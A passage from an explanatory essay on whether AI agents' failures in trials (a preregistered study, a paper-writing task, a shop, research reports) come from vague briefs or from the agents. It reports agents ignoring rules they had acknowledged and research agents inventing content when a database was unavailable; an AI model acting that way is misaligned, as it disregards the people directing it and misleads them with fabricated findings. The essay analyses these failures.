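After the Auden trial, Mollick asks whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness of the AI. One way to decide is to check whether the brief stated the missing information or a competent person would have inferred it. If neither is true, the instruction was at fault.

By that standard, most of these failures were the agents' fault. Mollick had asked for something fun. He had also asked the model to preregister its study (publish the plan before seeing any results), but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results. Kirgis and colleagues had set rules for the paper's length and the time to spend on exploration, and the agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run but then ignored them. A clearer brief could hardly have helped in these cases. A study of about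 1,000 research reports by older systems came to a similar conclusion. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, most of the systems had understood the assignment, but when they couldn't get into a database, they invented content instead of looking for another source. That is a failure of adaptability, because the agents had evidence that their plan wasn't working and continued with it.

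The brief explains more of the agent's failures in the shop. The instruction to "generate profits" didn't cover how to treat a colleague who asks for a discount, and the agent improved when Anthropic spelled out procedures. Ambiguous requests must also account for some of the failures inside OpenAI, but Naam had already allowed for them, along with unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, when he arrived at his 16-minute horizon for the company's agents. His allowance is an estimate, but varying it made little difference to his conclusions.

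It is less certain that a person with the same brief would have done better, because none of these trials gave that brief to a person. The two NeurIPS papers took their original researchers months and far more computing, so they don't show what those researchers could have done in six days. Mollick says he would doubt any human who promised him a profitable business for 20 minutes a month. For some work, the agent may already be the better choice. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, though the researchers would still be telling the internal model what to do.

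A person's advantage over an agent probably lies less in the first attempt than in how she follows it up. A human designer given the Auden brief might also have started with something dull, but she would have grown bored with it or shown Mollick a sketch before building 15 weeks of it. An agent may not get bored, but it can show a sketch. If the bookkeeper asks the agent for a list of reasons customers pay late and two sample reminders before it writes to anyone, she can tell within a minute that one reminder is too stiff for Harbour Café. If the list includes the studio's own late invoices, she may decide not to send any reminders.
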